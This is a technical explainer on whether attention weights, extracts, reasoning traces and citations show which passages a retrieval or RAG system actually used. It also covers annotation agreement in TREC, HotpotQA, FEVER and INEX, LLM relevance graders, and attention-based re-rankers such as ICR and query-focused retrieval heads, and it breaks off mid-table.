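# Whether attention and model-written explanations identify the evidence in passage retrieval

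## What counts as evidence in passage retrieval

Passage retrieval means searching a collection of documents for short stretches of text, usually paragraphs, that help answer a question. Search engines show these passages to people, while retrieval-augmented generation places them in the prompt of a language model, which writes an answer from them, often with citations. Anyone checking the answer needs to know which passages are the evidence for it. Two possible signs are the model's attention weights, which are numbers it computes while processing text, and the explanations it writes. How far either can be trusted depends on what "evidence" means, and the word has two meanings that are easily confused.

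### One question, three passages

Suppose someone asks "When did the Eiffel Tower open to the public?" and the collection holds these passages:

- The Paris passage: "Gustave Eiffel's iron tower in Paris admitted its first visitors in May 1889."
- The Las Vegas passage: "The Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas, a half-size replica, opened to the public in 1999."
- The bread passage: "Sourdough rises because wild yeast in the starter gives off gas."

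The Paris passage supports the right answer. Human annotators would mark it as relevant, which makes it the gold passage for this question. The Las Vegas passage is a distractor because it resembles the question but does not answer it.

The first search runs over the whole collection, so it must take little compute. Many systems use BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. BM25 would probably rank the Las Vegas passage first, because that passage repeats nearly the whole question. Other systems use dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and the system returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Dense retrieval can match "admitted its first visitors" with "open to the public", even though the two phrases share no words. Both methods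 usually return a fixed number of results, so in a small collection they also return the bread passage.

A re-ranker then reorders the shortlist. It is a slower, more capable model, which is practical here because it handles dozens of passages rather than millions. *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) sorts re-rankers by how many passages they compare at once. A pointwise re-ranker scores each passage alone against the question. A pairwise one picks the better of two passages and builds an order from many such choices. A listwise one takes in the whole shortlist and outputs an order or a set of scores. Only pairwise and listwise re-rankers can compare the Las Vegas passage directly with the Paris passage, and listwise ones need a much longer prompt to do it.

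Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, ran a complete system of this kind. They cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens, fetched 30 chunks per question with BM25, reordered them with the neural re-ranker ColBERT v2, and passed the top five to Command-R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. Command-R+ predicts which of the five chunks are relevant, predicts which ones it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and only then writes the answer with citations.

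### From tokens to attention mass

The language models in these systems are mostly transformers, a design Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The attention step has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. Qwen3-4B, one of the models on which Yan and colleagues built their re-ranker, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in total.

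Inside a head, every token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of one token with the keys of the others to set the weights, and the values hold the information that it then passes along. The attention weight that the token at position $t$ gives to the token at position $j$ is

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

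where $q_t$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $d$ the number of entries in each. The dot product $q_t \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The rest of the formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The sum stops at position $t$ because models that write from left to right mask all later tokens. Anyone who wants to read off the attention from a question to a set of passages must therefore put the passages first in the prompt.

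Suppose an attention head has $d = 4$, the question token "open" has the query (2, 0, 1, 1), and the token "1889" has the key (2, 1, 1, 1). Their dot product is 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a score of 3. The table below continues the calculation with invented scores for two tokens from each passage, assuming the head can attend only to these six tokens.

| Token | Passage | Score after division | Exponential | Attention weight |
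|---|---|---|---|---|
| admitted | Paris | 2 | 7.39 | 0.187 |
| 1889 | Paris | 3 | 20.09 | 0.507 |
| opened | Las Vegas | 2 | 7.39 | 0.187 |
| 1999 | Las Vegas | 1 | 2.72 | 0.069 |
| rises | Bread | 0 | 1.00 | 0.025 |
| yeast | Bread | 0 | 1.00 | 0.025 |

Adding up the weights within each passage gives its attention mass: 0.69 for Paris, 0.26 for Las Vegas and 0.05 for bread. A question has more than one token, so Yan and colleagues average over all of them. With $Q$ for the set of question positions and $I_i$ for the positions that passage $i$ occupies, the attention mass of the passage in one head is

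$$m_i = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{t \in Q} \sum_{j \in I_i} A_{t,j}$$

Suppose the token "Tower" gives 0.31 to the Paris passage, 0.60 to the Las Vegas passage and 0.09 to the bread passage. Averaged over "open" and "Tower", the masses become 0.50, 0.43 and 0.07. The gold passage still leads narrowly, but a different head could easily reverse the order, so the ranking depends heavily on which heads are used. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, 2024) adds up the attention from all heads in all layers. Yan and colleagues use two of the 1,152 heads, which they picked using 800 labelled examples.

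Attention mass is a share of a fixed total, which limits what can be inferred from a single value. Adding 40 more tokens with a score of 0 to the table, all from new passages, lowers the mass that "open" gives to the Paris passage from 0.69 to 0.35, though that passage's scores haven't changed and the original three passages keep their order. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed the same effect when they put whole collections of up to 10,000 documents into the prompt of a small model. In one layer, the gold document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Individual heads still ranked the gold document first more often than the model wrote its identifier correctly, although the heads' rankings also got worse. Whether a mass of 0.35 is high or low therefore depends on the prompt, and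 comparisons make sense only within a prompt.

The example also suggests that summing attention can favor long documents. If the 40 extra tokens all belong to the bread passage, its mass from "open" rises to 0.53, which is more than the Paris passage receives. Chen and colleagues argue that summing does not favor long documents, because the weights from each question token add up to 1, but a fixed total prevents this only if the head gives irrelevant tokens almost no attention. They also subtract the attention that each document draws when the question is just "N/A", which should remove much of the problem.

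The attention weight on a token does not measure the token's influence. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, so a large weight on a token with a small value vector changes little. In the upper layers, the vector at "1889" also contains information that lower layers mixed in from earlier words. Chen and colleagues found strong attention on tokens with no bearing on relevance, such as punctuation.

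Some layers don't produce a complete set of attention weights to read. Gemma 3, an open Google model described in Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, has five local layers for every global one, and a token in a local layer can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. A passage further back gets zero weight in that layer, but its content may still reach the answer through the global layers. Of the 101 model entries in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 27 combine local and global layers. Another 15 combine attention with recurrent or linear layers, many of which keep a running summary of the text and never form the usual table of token-to-token weights.

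### Extracts, reasoning traces and citations

Only people who can run the model and inspect its internals can see its attention weights. Models output written explanations as ordinary text, and in retrieval these explanations take three main forms.

An extract is text that a model copies from a document as its reason for a judgment. For example, a model asked why the Paris passage is relevant might copy "admitted its first visitors in May 1889". Research on explanation also uses a stricter term, the rationale. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) defines it as a condensed version of the input that is short and simple enough for a person to understand and that leads the model to the same prediction as the full input. An extract may not meet the second condition, so someone has to run the model on the extract alone and check whether its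 judgment stays the same.

A reasoning trace is what the model writes before it gives its ranking or answer. In the example, the model might write that the Las Vegas tower is a replica, so its date does not apply, and that "admitted its first visitors" means "opened". Yan and colleagues value such traces because they include facts that the question omits. They feed the trace into a second model that computes attention from the trace to the passages, so their system uses the written explanation and the attention weights together.

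A citation is a marker in the answer that names a passage as the source of a statement. Wallat and colleagues found that Command-R+ attached its citations to spans with a median length of four tokens. The span might be just "1889", while the claim that needs support is that the Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1889. Some systems add citations only after the model has finished its answer, by running a separate search for a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues point out that such a citation cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer, however well it fits.

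### Support and use

Whether a passage supports an answer is a separate question from whether the model used it. A person can settle the first by comparing the passage with the answer, without knowing anything about the model. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source that passes this check a corroborative attribution, and they note that it would remain valid if a different model had produced the same answer. They list several standards for the check, including exact match and entailment. Exact match requires the words of the statement to occur in the source. This is too lenient for the span "1889", since any passage with that date would pass, and too strict for the full sentence, since the Paris passage uses other words. Entailment requires the statement to follow from the source. The Paris passage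 meets that standard if the reader knows that Gustave Eiffel's iron tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower. Judging support therefore depends a little on background knowledge, which is one reason annotators sometimes disagree.

A particular model uses a passage if the passage affects its output, meaning that the model would have written something else if the passage had been different or absent. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution and define it for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the document in question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation because removing a passage and running the model again (an ablation) requires no new training.

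A passage can support an answer even when the model did not use the passage to produce it. The opening date of the Eiffel Tower appears on many web pages, so a model may well have 1889 in its parametric memory (what it knows from training). It could write 1889 from memory, find the same year in the Paris passage and cite that passage. The citation would be correct, and the output would be identical to that of a model that took the date from the passage. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model that answers "Berlin" from memory when asked for the capital of Germany may cite a document that names the capital, or one about Berlin's nightlife merely because the word occurs in it. Changing the date in the Paris passage to 1887 would help show whether the model used the passage. If it still answers 1889, the passage did not determine the date. The answer does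 have contributive sources in Worledge and colleagues' original sense, but they are web pages in the training data, not passages in the prompt.

This case is also a problem for measuring use by removing passages. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation passage correctly stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model already knows this, deleting the passage changes nothing, so its score is near zero, as the bread passage's would be. A low score for use therefore doesn't show that a passage is irrelevant. The score also depends on the model. When Trinh and colleagues trained models further on some of the documents, the scores from three of the four methods they tested shifted downward.

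A passage can also cause an answer without supporting it. Suppose the model overlooks the word "replica" in the Las Vegas passage and answers 1999. A search for supporting passages would find none and would leave the error unexplained. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues observe, a contributive method would identify the passage that the model misinterpreted, which someone trying to repair the system needs to know.

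Researchers who study explanations usually call the two qualities plausibility and faithfulness. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. In retrieval, researchers usually measure plausibility as overlap with the passages or words that annotators marked. Plausibility is close to support but not the same. An extract from the Las Vegas passage that consists only of "opened to the public in 1999" could convince a hurried reader, even though it leaves out what opened.

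Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. Wallat and colleagues point to earlier work in which a "faithful" answer is one that the cited document supports, which is a separate question from whether the document caused the answer. They define a faithful citation as one where the document both supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model misreads the Las Vegas passage, answers 1999 and cites the passage. The citation is unfaithful by their definition because the passage doesn't support the answer, but faithful by the definition of Agarwal and colleagues because it names the passage that produced the mistake.

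## Scoring a model's choice of evidence against human annotations

Researchers measure plausibility against human annotations, which mark whole passages, single sentences or exact stretches of text, depending on the collection. Annotators agree with each other much less than the word "gold" suggests, so a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second annotator would score.

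### Grades for whole passages

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, builds test collections for search systems. Its 2019 Deep Learning collection, still a common benchmark for re-rankers, pairs 43 questions from Bing users with about 8.8 million passages. Assessors couldn't read that many passages for each question, so the organizers used pooling. They gathered the top ten passages from each of 75 systems, added more with a separate selection tool, and asked assessors to grade only those. Passages outside the pool count as irrelevant in scoring.

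The assessors used a scale from 0 to 3, and Farzi and Dietz (2025) spell it out for a language model in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*. A passage gets 3 if it is dedicated to the question and contains the exact answer, and 2 if it has some answer that is unclear or buried in other material. It gets 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer the question, and 0 if it is unrelated. On this scale the Paris passage would get 3, the Las Vegas passage 1 and the bread passage 0. BEIR, another common benchmark, combines 18 existing datasets and keeps their original judgments, so some of its questions have graded passages and others have only yes-or-no marks.

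Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had the 2019 passages graded again. Eight retrieval researchers took part, two per question. They received the original descriptions of the grades but not the grades themselves. To measure agreement, the study used Cohen's κ, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

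Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two annotators who agree on 70% of passages, when chance would give 50%, have a κ of 0.4. Between the original assessors and the new annotators, κ was only 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades, and 0.28 to 0.31 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not. The new annotators agreed somewhat better with each other (0.19 to 0.27 on four grades). They regraded only a sample of the irrelevant passages, which are usually easy to grade, and this probably lowers the κ values.

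Much of the disagreement arose because the collection has only the typed queries, whereas older TREC collections also include a written description of what the searcher wants. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected nearly every passage, having imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions. Some annotators also rejected passages that made sense only in context, such as an answer to "do goldfish grow" that calls the goldfish "it". Passages cut from longer documents often have this problem.

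Disagreement about single passages mostly cancels out when researchers compare whole systems. Parry and colleagues scored the systems with many mixtures of old and new judgments and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ was about 0.9, so roughly 95% of system pairs kept their order. Re-rankers built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank more than most systems.

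The new grades also let us estimate how well a person would score. A ranking based on the annotators' averaged grades reached an nDCG@10 of 0.81 against the original judgments. The best re-rankers already score between 0.78 and 0.80 on this collection. A re-ranker that scored 0.90 might simply have learned the original assessors' preferences.

### Supporting sentences

A grade for a passage doesn't show which part of it matters. Two widely used datasets record this at the level of sentences.

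To build HotpotQA, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write a question that required both. The workers then marked the sentences needed to answer it. One worker asked for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other paragraph links Wood to the band Malfunkshun. The two paragraphs contain five supporting sentences. In the usual test, a model receives the two gold paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which the researchers retrieved by word overlap with the question.

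To see how well people agree, Yang and colleagues gave each of 1,000 questions to at least three more workers and compared the original worker's response with the closest new one. The original workers' F1, which combines precision and recall, was 91.4 out of 100 for the answer alone and 82.6 for the answer and supporting sentences together. Only 52.3% of responses matched exactly on both. The researchers suggest that choosing supporting sentences is more subjective than answering.

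FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) consists of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Trained annotators, all native speakers of US English, labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and selected the sentences that justified the label. They had to ask whether those sentences alone, without their own knowledge, would give them strong reason to believe or reject the claim. For example, "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

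Five annotators labeled the same 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 by Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two people. Agreement was higher in later datasets built on the same pattern, at 0.74 for CHEF and 0.79 for the Chinese dataset that *CFEVER* (2024) introduced. All three values measure agreement on the label, and people can agree that a claim is true while selecting different sentences as proof.

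Thorne and colleagues compared the evidence sentences chosen by regular annotators with those chosen by expert annotators, who had no suggested time limit and searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. The experts also selected 95% of the regular annotators' sentences, but the regular annotators found only 72% of the experts' sentences. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings. A model that selects an unmarked sentence may therefore have found good evidence that a hurried annotator left out.

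### Highlighted text

The INEX initiative, a series of evaluation campaigns for searching structured documents, collected the most detailed marks. Its assessors were unpaid participants, and where possible each judged a topic they had written. They read whole articles and highlighted the relevant text with an online tool. *Overview of the INEX 2009 Ad Hoc Track*, by Geva, Kamps and colleagues, reports that that year's assessors were told to mark "all, and only, relevant text" and to judge relevance by a written description of the information need. They went through 50,725 articles for 68 topics and found relevant text in 4,858.

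In *Sound and Complete Relevance Assessment for XML Retrieval*, Piwowarski, Trotman and Lalmas measured agreement on 15 topics from 2006 that two people had judged independently. They divided the number of characters both people had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The average was 0.31, and individual topics ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. By the same measure, agreement was higher, at 0.57, on which articles contained anything relevant.

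Often one assessor marks more text than the other. On one topic, the first assessor highlighted 99% of the text that the second did, but marked more than twice as much overall, so their agreement was only 0.40. Piwowarski and colleagues also found that assessors highlighted on average 94% of a paragraph that had any relevant text, compared with 32% of a whole article. This supports the common practice of treating a paragraph as one unit of evidence.

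### Measures for ranked passages

The usual score for a ranking is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each passage contributes its grade, divided by a discount that grows with its rank. The total is then divided by the highest total that any order could reach:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{\text{IDCG@10}} \sum_{r=1}^{10} \frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $g_r$ is the grade of the passage at rank $r$, and IDCG@10 is the sum for the best possible order. With a single gold passage of grade 1, IDCG@10 is 1, and the score depends only on that passage's rank. The score is $1/\log_2 2 = 1.00$ at rank 1, $1/\log_2 3 = 0.63$ at rank 2, $1/\log_2 11 = 0.29$ at rank 10, and 0 at rank 11.

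If BM25 puts the Las Vegas passage first and the Paris passage second, it scores 0.63 when only the Paris passage counts as relevant. With the TREC grades, the same order scores 0.80, which is its sum, $1 + 3 \times 0.63 = 2.89$, divided by the best possible sum, $3 + 0.63 = 3.63$. The score is higher because the Las Vegas passage gets some credit for being on a related subject. Some versions of the formula replace the grade $g$ with $2^g - 1$, which gives 0.71 here, so scores are comparable only if they use the same version.

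Recall@k is the share of a question's gold passages that appear among the first $k$ results. All-recall counts a question as a success only if all its gold passages appear there. The difference matters when an answer needs several passages, as in HotpotQA. A system that always finds exactly one of two gold paragraphs in its top five has a Recall@5 of 0.5, and so does a system that finds both for half the questions and neither for the rest. Their all-recall values are 0 and 0.5, respectively.

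Extra passages don't lower recall, and in practice they often do less harm than missing evidence. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several retrieval systems on 2,099 questions about five Chinese prose writers. Each writer returns to the same themes, so people or models could easily mistake other passages for evidence. A language model judged whether the retrieved text covered the required quotations. Across systems and question types, answer correctness rose closely with evidence recall (a correlation of 0.96) but not with precision. The system with the most correct answers had a precision of only 2.1%. When a different model wrote the answers, however, higher precision went with better answers to questions that drew on three or more documents.

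### Measures for highlighted text

For highlighted text, precision is the share of the model's highlights that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's marks that the model highlighted. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table shows three ways a model might highlight a 1,000-character document in which people marked 200 characters. The last column uses a variant from INEX 2009 that gives precision four times the importance of recall.

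| Characters the model highlights | Of these, marked by people | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision-weighted F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 180 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 (everything) | 200 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

Recall alone is useless here, since a model can reach 1.00 by highlighting the whole document. The model that highlights 500 characters scores higher on F1 than the one that picks out a short, correct phrase of 60 characters, but much lower on the precision-weighted score. The short phrase may well be more useful to someone checking an answer, but it is not more useful to someone collecting everything on a subject.

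The agreement between INEX assessors can serve as a rough standard for a model's score. Their overlap of 0.31 corresponds to an F1 of 0.47, so a model with that F1 would match one assessor about as well as another person did. The comparison is imperfect because the human figure includes articles in which only one assessor found anything relevant, whereas models have an easier task in studies that use only documents already known to be relevant.

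### What the scores leave out

Pooling leaves relevant passages unjudged. If the collection contained another passage giving the tower's opening date and no earlier system had retrieved it, a new re-ranker that placed it first would lose points for a correct choice. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) examined this problem in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, after a competition on their dataset. Volunteers checked evidence that the competing systems had returned for 618 claims and found 308 new sets of valid evidence. They also found that 87 claims labeled as lacking enough information should have been labeled supported or refuted. Systems had lost points on the checked claims, so missing evidence and wrong labels are probably less common in the whole dataset.

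Incomplete judgments do less damage to comparisons between systems. When Piwowarski and colleagues rebuilt the INEX pools without the results of one participating group at a time, fewer than 1% of system pairs changed order significantly. This is reassuring for systems that resemble the original participants, but a new kind of system may retrieve passages that none of them found. Researchers who score citations often avoid this problem by checking whether the cited passage entails the statement, even if no annotator marked that passage.

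A question can also have several sufficient sets of evidence. If one passage answers a question on its own and two others answer it only together, a model that returns the single passage has found enough evidence, but its recall over the three marked passages is 0.33. FEVER avoids this problem by recording separate sets and requiring only one complete set. HotpotQA records one set per question, and its workers saw only two paragraphs, so a third paragraph stating the same fact would count as wrong. The set may also contain more than a reader needs. Yang and colleagues estimated that one of the two paragraphs was enough for about 6% of the questions they sampled.

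Even with complete annotations, agreement with people doesn't show what the model used, since a model that answers from memory and then points to the gold passage gets a perfect score. In HotpotQA, for example, Yang and colleagues presented supporting sentences as a test of explainability, but their baseline chose them with a separate classifier trained on the workers' annotations. The classifier shared its lower layers with the part that answered questions, but nothing required the answer to depend on the sentences it chose. Its score of about 67 for supporting sentences measures how well it learned to predict what people mark. An ablation would be needed to show that the model used those sentences.

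### Language models as graders

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to grade passages instead. Farzi and Dietz, summarizing earlier work, report that models and people agree on grades with a κ of about 0.40, and that the two sets of grades rank systems similarly, with a τ above 0.9. They also note that a single grade doesn't show why the model chose it. Their own method asks the model to grade exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit separately before it gives an overall grade, so a person can check each step.

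In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) compared models and experts more directly. Four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded 812 pairs of queries and legal documents as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2). Agreement between pairs of auditors ranged from about 0.55 to 0.73, measured with a form of κ that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the auditors and three models, each tested with two prompts, ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. The weighting makes these values look higher than those Parry and colleagues found, so the two sets of values are not directly comparable.

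All three models graded more leniently than the auditors. DeepSeek-V3.2 with the simpler prompt graded only 0.08 points above the auditors' average, while GPT-5-mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 graded about half a point above it. On the 360 pairs that the auditors unanimously called irrelevant, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed about three-quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini only about half. Asking the models to write a short justification before the grade changed their average error by no more than 0.02 points.

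The models' grades still put 15 search systems in nearly the same order as the auditors' grades did, with τ above 0.90 for nDCG@10. The order was less reliable for precision and recall over the first ten results. Those measures treat relevance as yes or no, so an irrelevant document that a model wrongly grades 1 counts in full, whereas nDCG gives it half the gain of a document graded 2. That may explain part of the difference. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of BM25, which limits how far the result applies to other systems.

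A high τ across a mixed group of systems can also hide errors in ranking the best ones, which matters when choosing between two strong re-rankers. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which τ fell to about 0.51 when the comparison included only the 20 best systems.

Leniency is common but not universal. Saha, Mitra and Dutta also asked models to highlight relevant text, but first had them judge whole INEX documents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, accepted 90% to 94% of the relevant documents but correctly rejected only about 30% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4.1-mini was stricter, rejecting 78% to 80% of those irrelevant documents but accepting only 61% to 72% of the relevant ones. Most of the models in these two studies are small, so the figures describe inexpensive graders better than they describe the best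 current models. Because bias varies between models, anyone relying on a model's grades first needs to measure its bias on a sample of human judgments from the same collection.

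## Ranking passages by the attention they receive from the question

Attention mass can serve directly as a relevance score. The system puts the shortlisted passages and the question into one prompt, runs the model, and sorts the passages by the attention they receive from the question. This signal is plausible to the extent that the resulting order agrees with annotators' grades.

Researchers first used attention for related purposes. In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2021), Izacard and Grave used a reader, a model that writes an answer from retrieved passages. They trained a retriever to prefer the passages that received the most attention while the reader wrote, so nobody had to mark gold passages. To improve answers, Peysakhovich and Lerer's attention sorting (2023) reorders the passages in a prompt by the attention they receive from only the prompt's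 last token, just as the model begins its answer.

### In-context re-ranking

Chen and colleagues built a re-ranker on the same assumption and called it in-context re-ranking, or ICR. Its prompt contains an instruction, the passages and then the search query. If the query is a question, the instruction is to answer it from the passages. Otherwise, the instruction is to find relevant information in them. Chen and colleagues list the passages in reverse, with the first search's top result next to the query, because this worked better in early trials.

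ICR scores each passage token $j$ by the attention it receives from the question, summed over all heads and averaged over the question tokens $Q$:

$$s_j(q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{h} \sum_{t \in Q} A^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

Some of this attention has nothing to do with the question. Besides punctuation, titles and names attract it whatever the question is, as do passages at either end of the prompt. ICR therefore subtracts each token's score for the question "N/A":

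$$c_j = s_j(q) - s_j(\text{N/A})$$

Computing the second score takes only about 30% more time. The passages come before the question, so their keys and values stay the same and the system can reuse them.

Suppose the Las Vegas passage comes first in the prompt and has an attention mass of 0.30 with the real question and 0.25 with "N/A", while the Paris passage has 0.22 and 0.08. Without the correction, the Las Vegas passage would rank first. Subtracting the "N/A" values leaves 0.05 for Las Vegas and 0.14 for Paris, so the gold passage ranks first. The correction can't remove the extra attention a passage gets from sharing words with the question, because "N/A" shares no words with either passage. *ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate adjustment for that.

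Before adding up a passage's token scores, ICR drops any that are more than two standard deviations below the passage's average, because a large negative score could cancel out real evidence elsewhere in the passage. A full stop, for example, gets such a score if it receives a lot of attention with "N/A" and little with the real question.

Summing over tokens may favor long passages. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how far calibration prevents this, using more than 4,000 BEIR examples in which the gold passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. Calibration removed much of the length bias. With Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, ICR scored the gold passage above the longest irrelevant one in 31% of cases without calibration and 59% with it. GPT-4, which wrote out a ranking instead,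 ranked the gold passage higher in 67% of cases.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. They used two datasets where one passage can be enough, SciFact (scientific claims) and FiQA (questions about finance), and two that require several passages. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Version | SciFact and FiQA, nDCG@10 | MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, Recall@5 |
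|---|---|---|
| Full ICR | 57.1 | 64.3 |
| Without calibration | 50.0 | 58.2 |
| Attention from the last question token only | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| Without both | 40.5 | 45.7 |

The last row is equivalent to attention sorting. Using every question token matters more than calibration, especially when the answer depends on several passages. Different words in the question may then relate to different passages, and a ranking based only on the last token may miss some of them.

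### Comparison with a written ranking

The usual alternative is to have the model write the ranking. Sun and colleagues introduced RankGPT in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023). It asks a model to list the passages' identifiers in order of relevance, usually for 20 passages at a time. It starts at the bottom of the shortlist and moves up ten places after each ranking, so that a good passage can reach the top. A shortlist of 100 passages takes nine rankings, whereas ICR processes all 100 passages together without generating any text.

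Chen and colleagues ran both methods on the top 100 BM25 results from nine BEIR datasets and two TREC collections. With Mistral 7B, ICR averaged 46.6 and RankGPT 40.1. However, Mistral wrote its ranking in a usable format only 34% of the time, so the comparison partly measures how well Mistral follows instructions. With Llama-3.1 8B, which got the format right 99% of the time, ICR's lead shrank to half a point (49.1 to 48.6).

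The paper's main figure for Llama, an 8.4-point lead for ICR, is an average over questions instead of datasets. Many of the questions come from FEVER, where ICR leads by 18 points. On the 2020 TREC collection, the written ranking scored 63.9 and ICR scored 51.9. Chen and colleagues suspect that Llama's training included ranking examples from the same source, which would help it write rankings and might also distort its attention.

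ICR has a clearer advantage in speed. On SciFact it took less than half as long as RankGPT, even though RankGPT ran on faster software, vLLM. At the time, vLLM did not let users read attention weights, which is a practical obstacle to using ICR in a working system.

### Choosing the heads

ICR weights all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1 8B equally, although many of them have little to do with relevance. Researchers have proposed several ways to select the useful ones.

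Wenhao Wu and colleagues, in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2025), looked for heads that copy. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. A head copies a token if, while the model writes that token, the head gives its largest attention weight to the same token in the needle. With $a$ for the needle's tokens and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copies, the head's score is

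$$R(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|}$$

A head's score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies six of ten scores 0.6. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) object that this score misses heads that match text by meaning. For example, a head might connect "open to the public" with "admitted its first visitors" without copying a word.

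Zhang and colleagues instead measure how much attention mass a head gives to the gold passages while the model processes the question. With $T$ for a set of labelled questions, $G$ for a question's gold passages and $m_i^{(h)}$ for the attention mass of passage $i$ in head $h$, the score is

$$\text{QR}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(q,G) \in T} \; \sum_{i \in G} m_i^{(h)}(q)$$

Zhang and colleagues call the top-scoring heads QRHeads, for query-focused retrieval heads. For re-ranking, they selected the heads using only 128 examples from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. They kept 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in a model with 70 billion, then ranked passages by the average attention mass in those heads, with ICR's calibration. The selection is fairly stable. For two models, they drew three separate samples of 128 questions,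 and any two samples agreed on at least 50 of the top 64 heads.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from the new formula or from the more realistic questions, and most of it came from the formula. On BEIR with shuffled shortlists, Llama-3.1 8B scored 42.8 with all heads and 43.4 with the copying heads. Applying the new formula to the old needle tests raised the score to 46.8, and switching to Natural Questions then raised it to 47.5.

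The QR score has a weakness that Tran and colleagues set out to fix: it ignores how much attention the distractors get. Their contrastive score compares the gold passage's mass $m_+$ with the masses $m_i$ of a set $D$ of distractors:

$$\text{CoRe}(h) = \frac{\exp(m_+^{(h)}/\tau)}{\exp(m_+^{(h)}/\tau) + \sum_{i \in D} \exp(m_i^{(h)}/\tau)}$$

This is the same softmax that produces attention weights, with a temperature $\tau$ that controls how much small differences count. The table compares two invented heads at $\tau = 0.1$, with one gold passage and one distractor.

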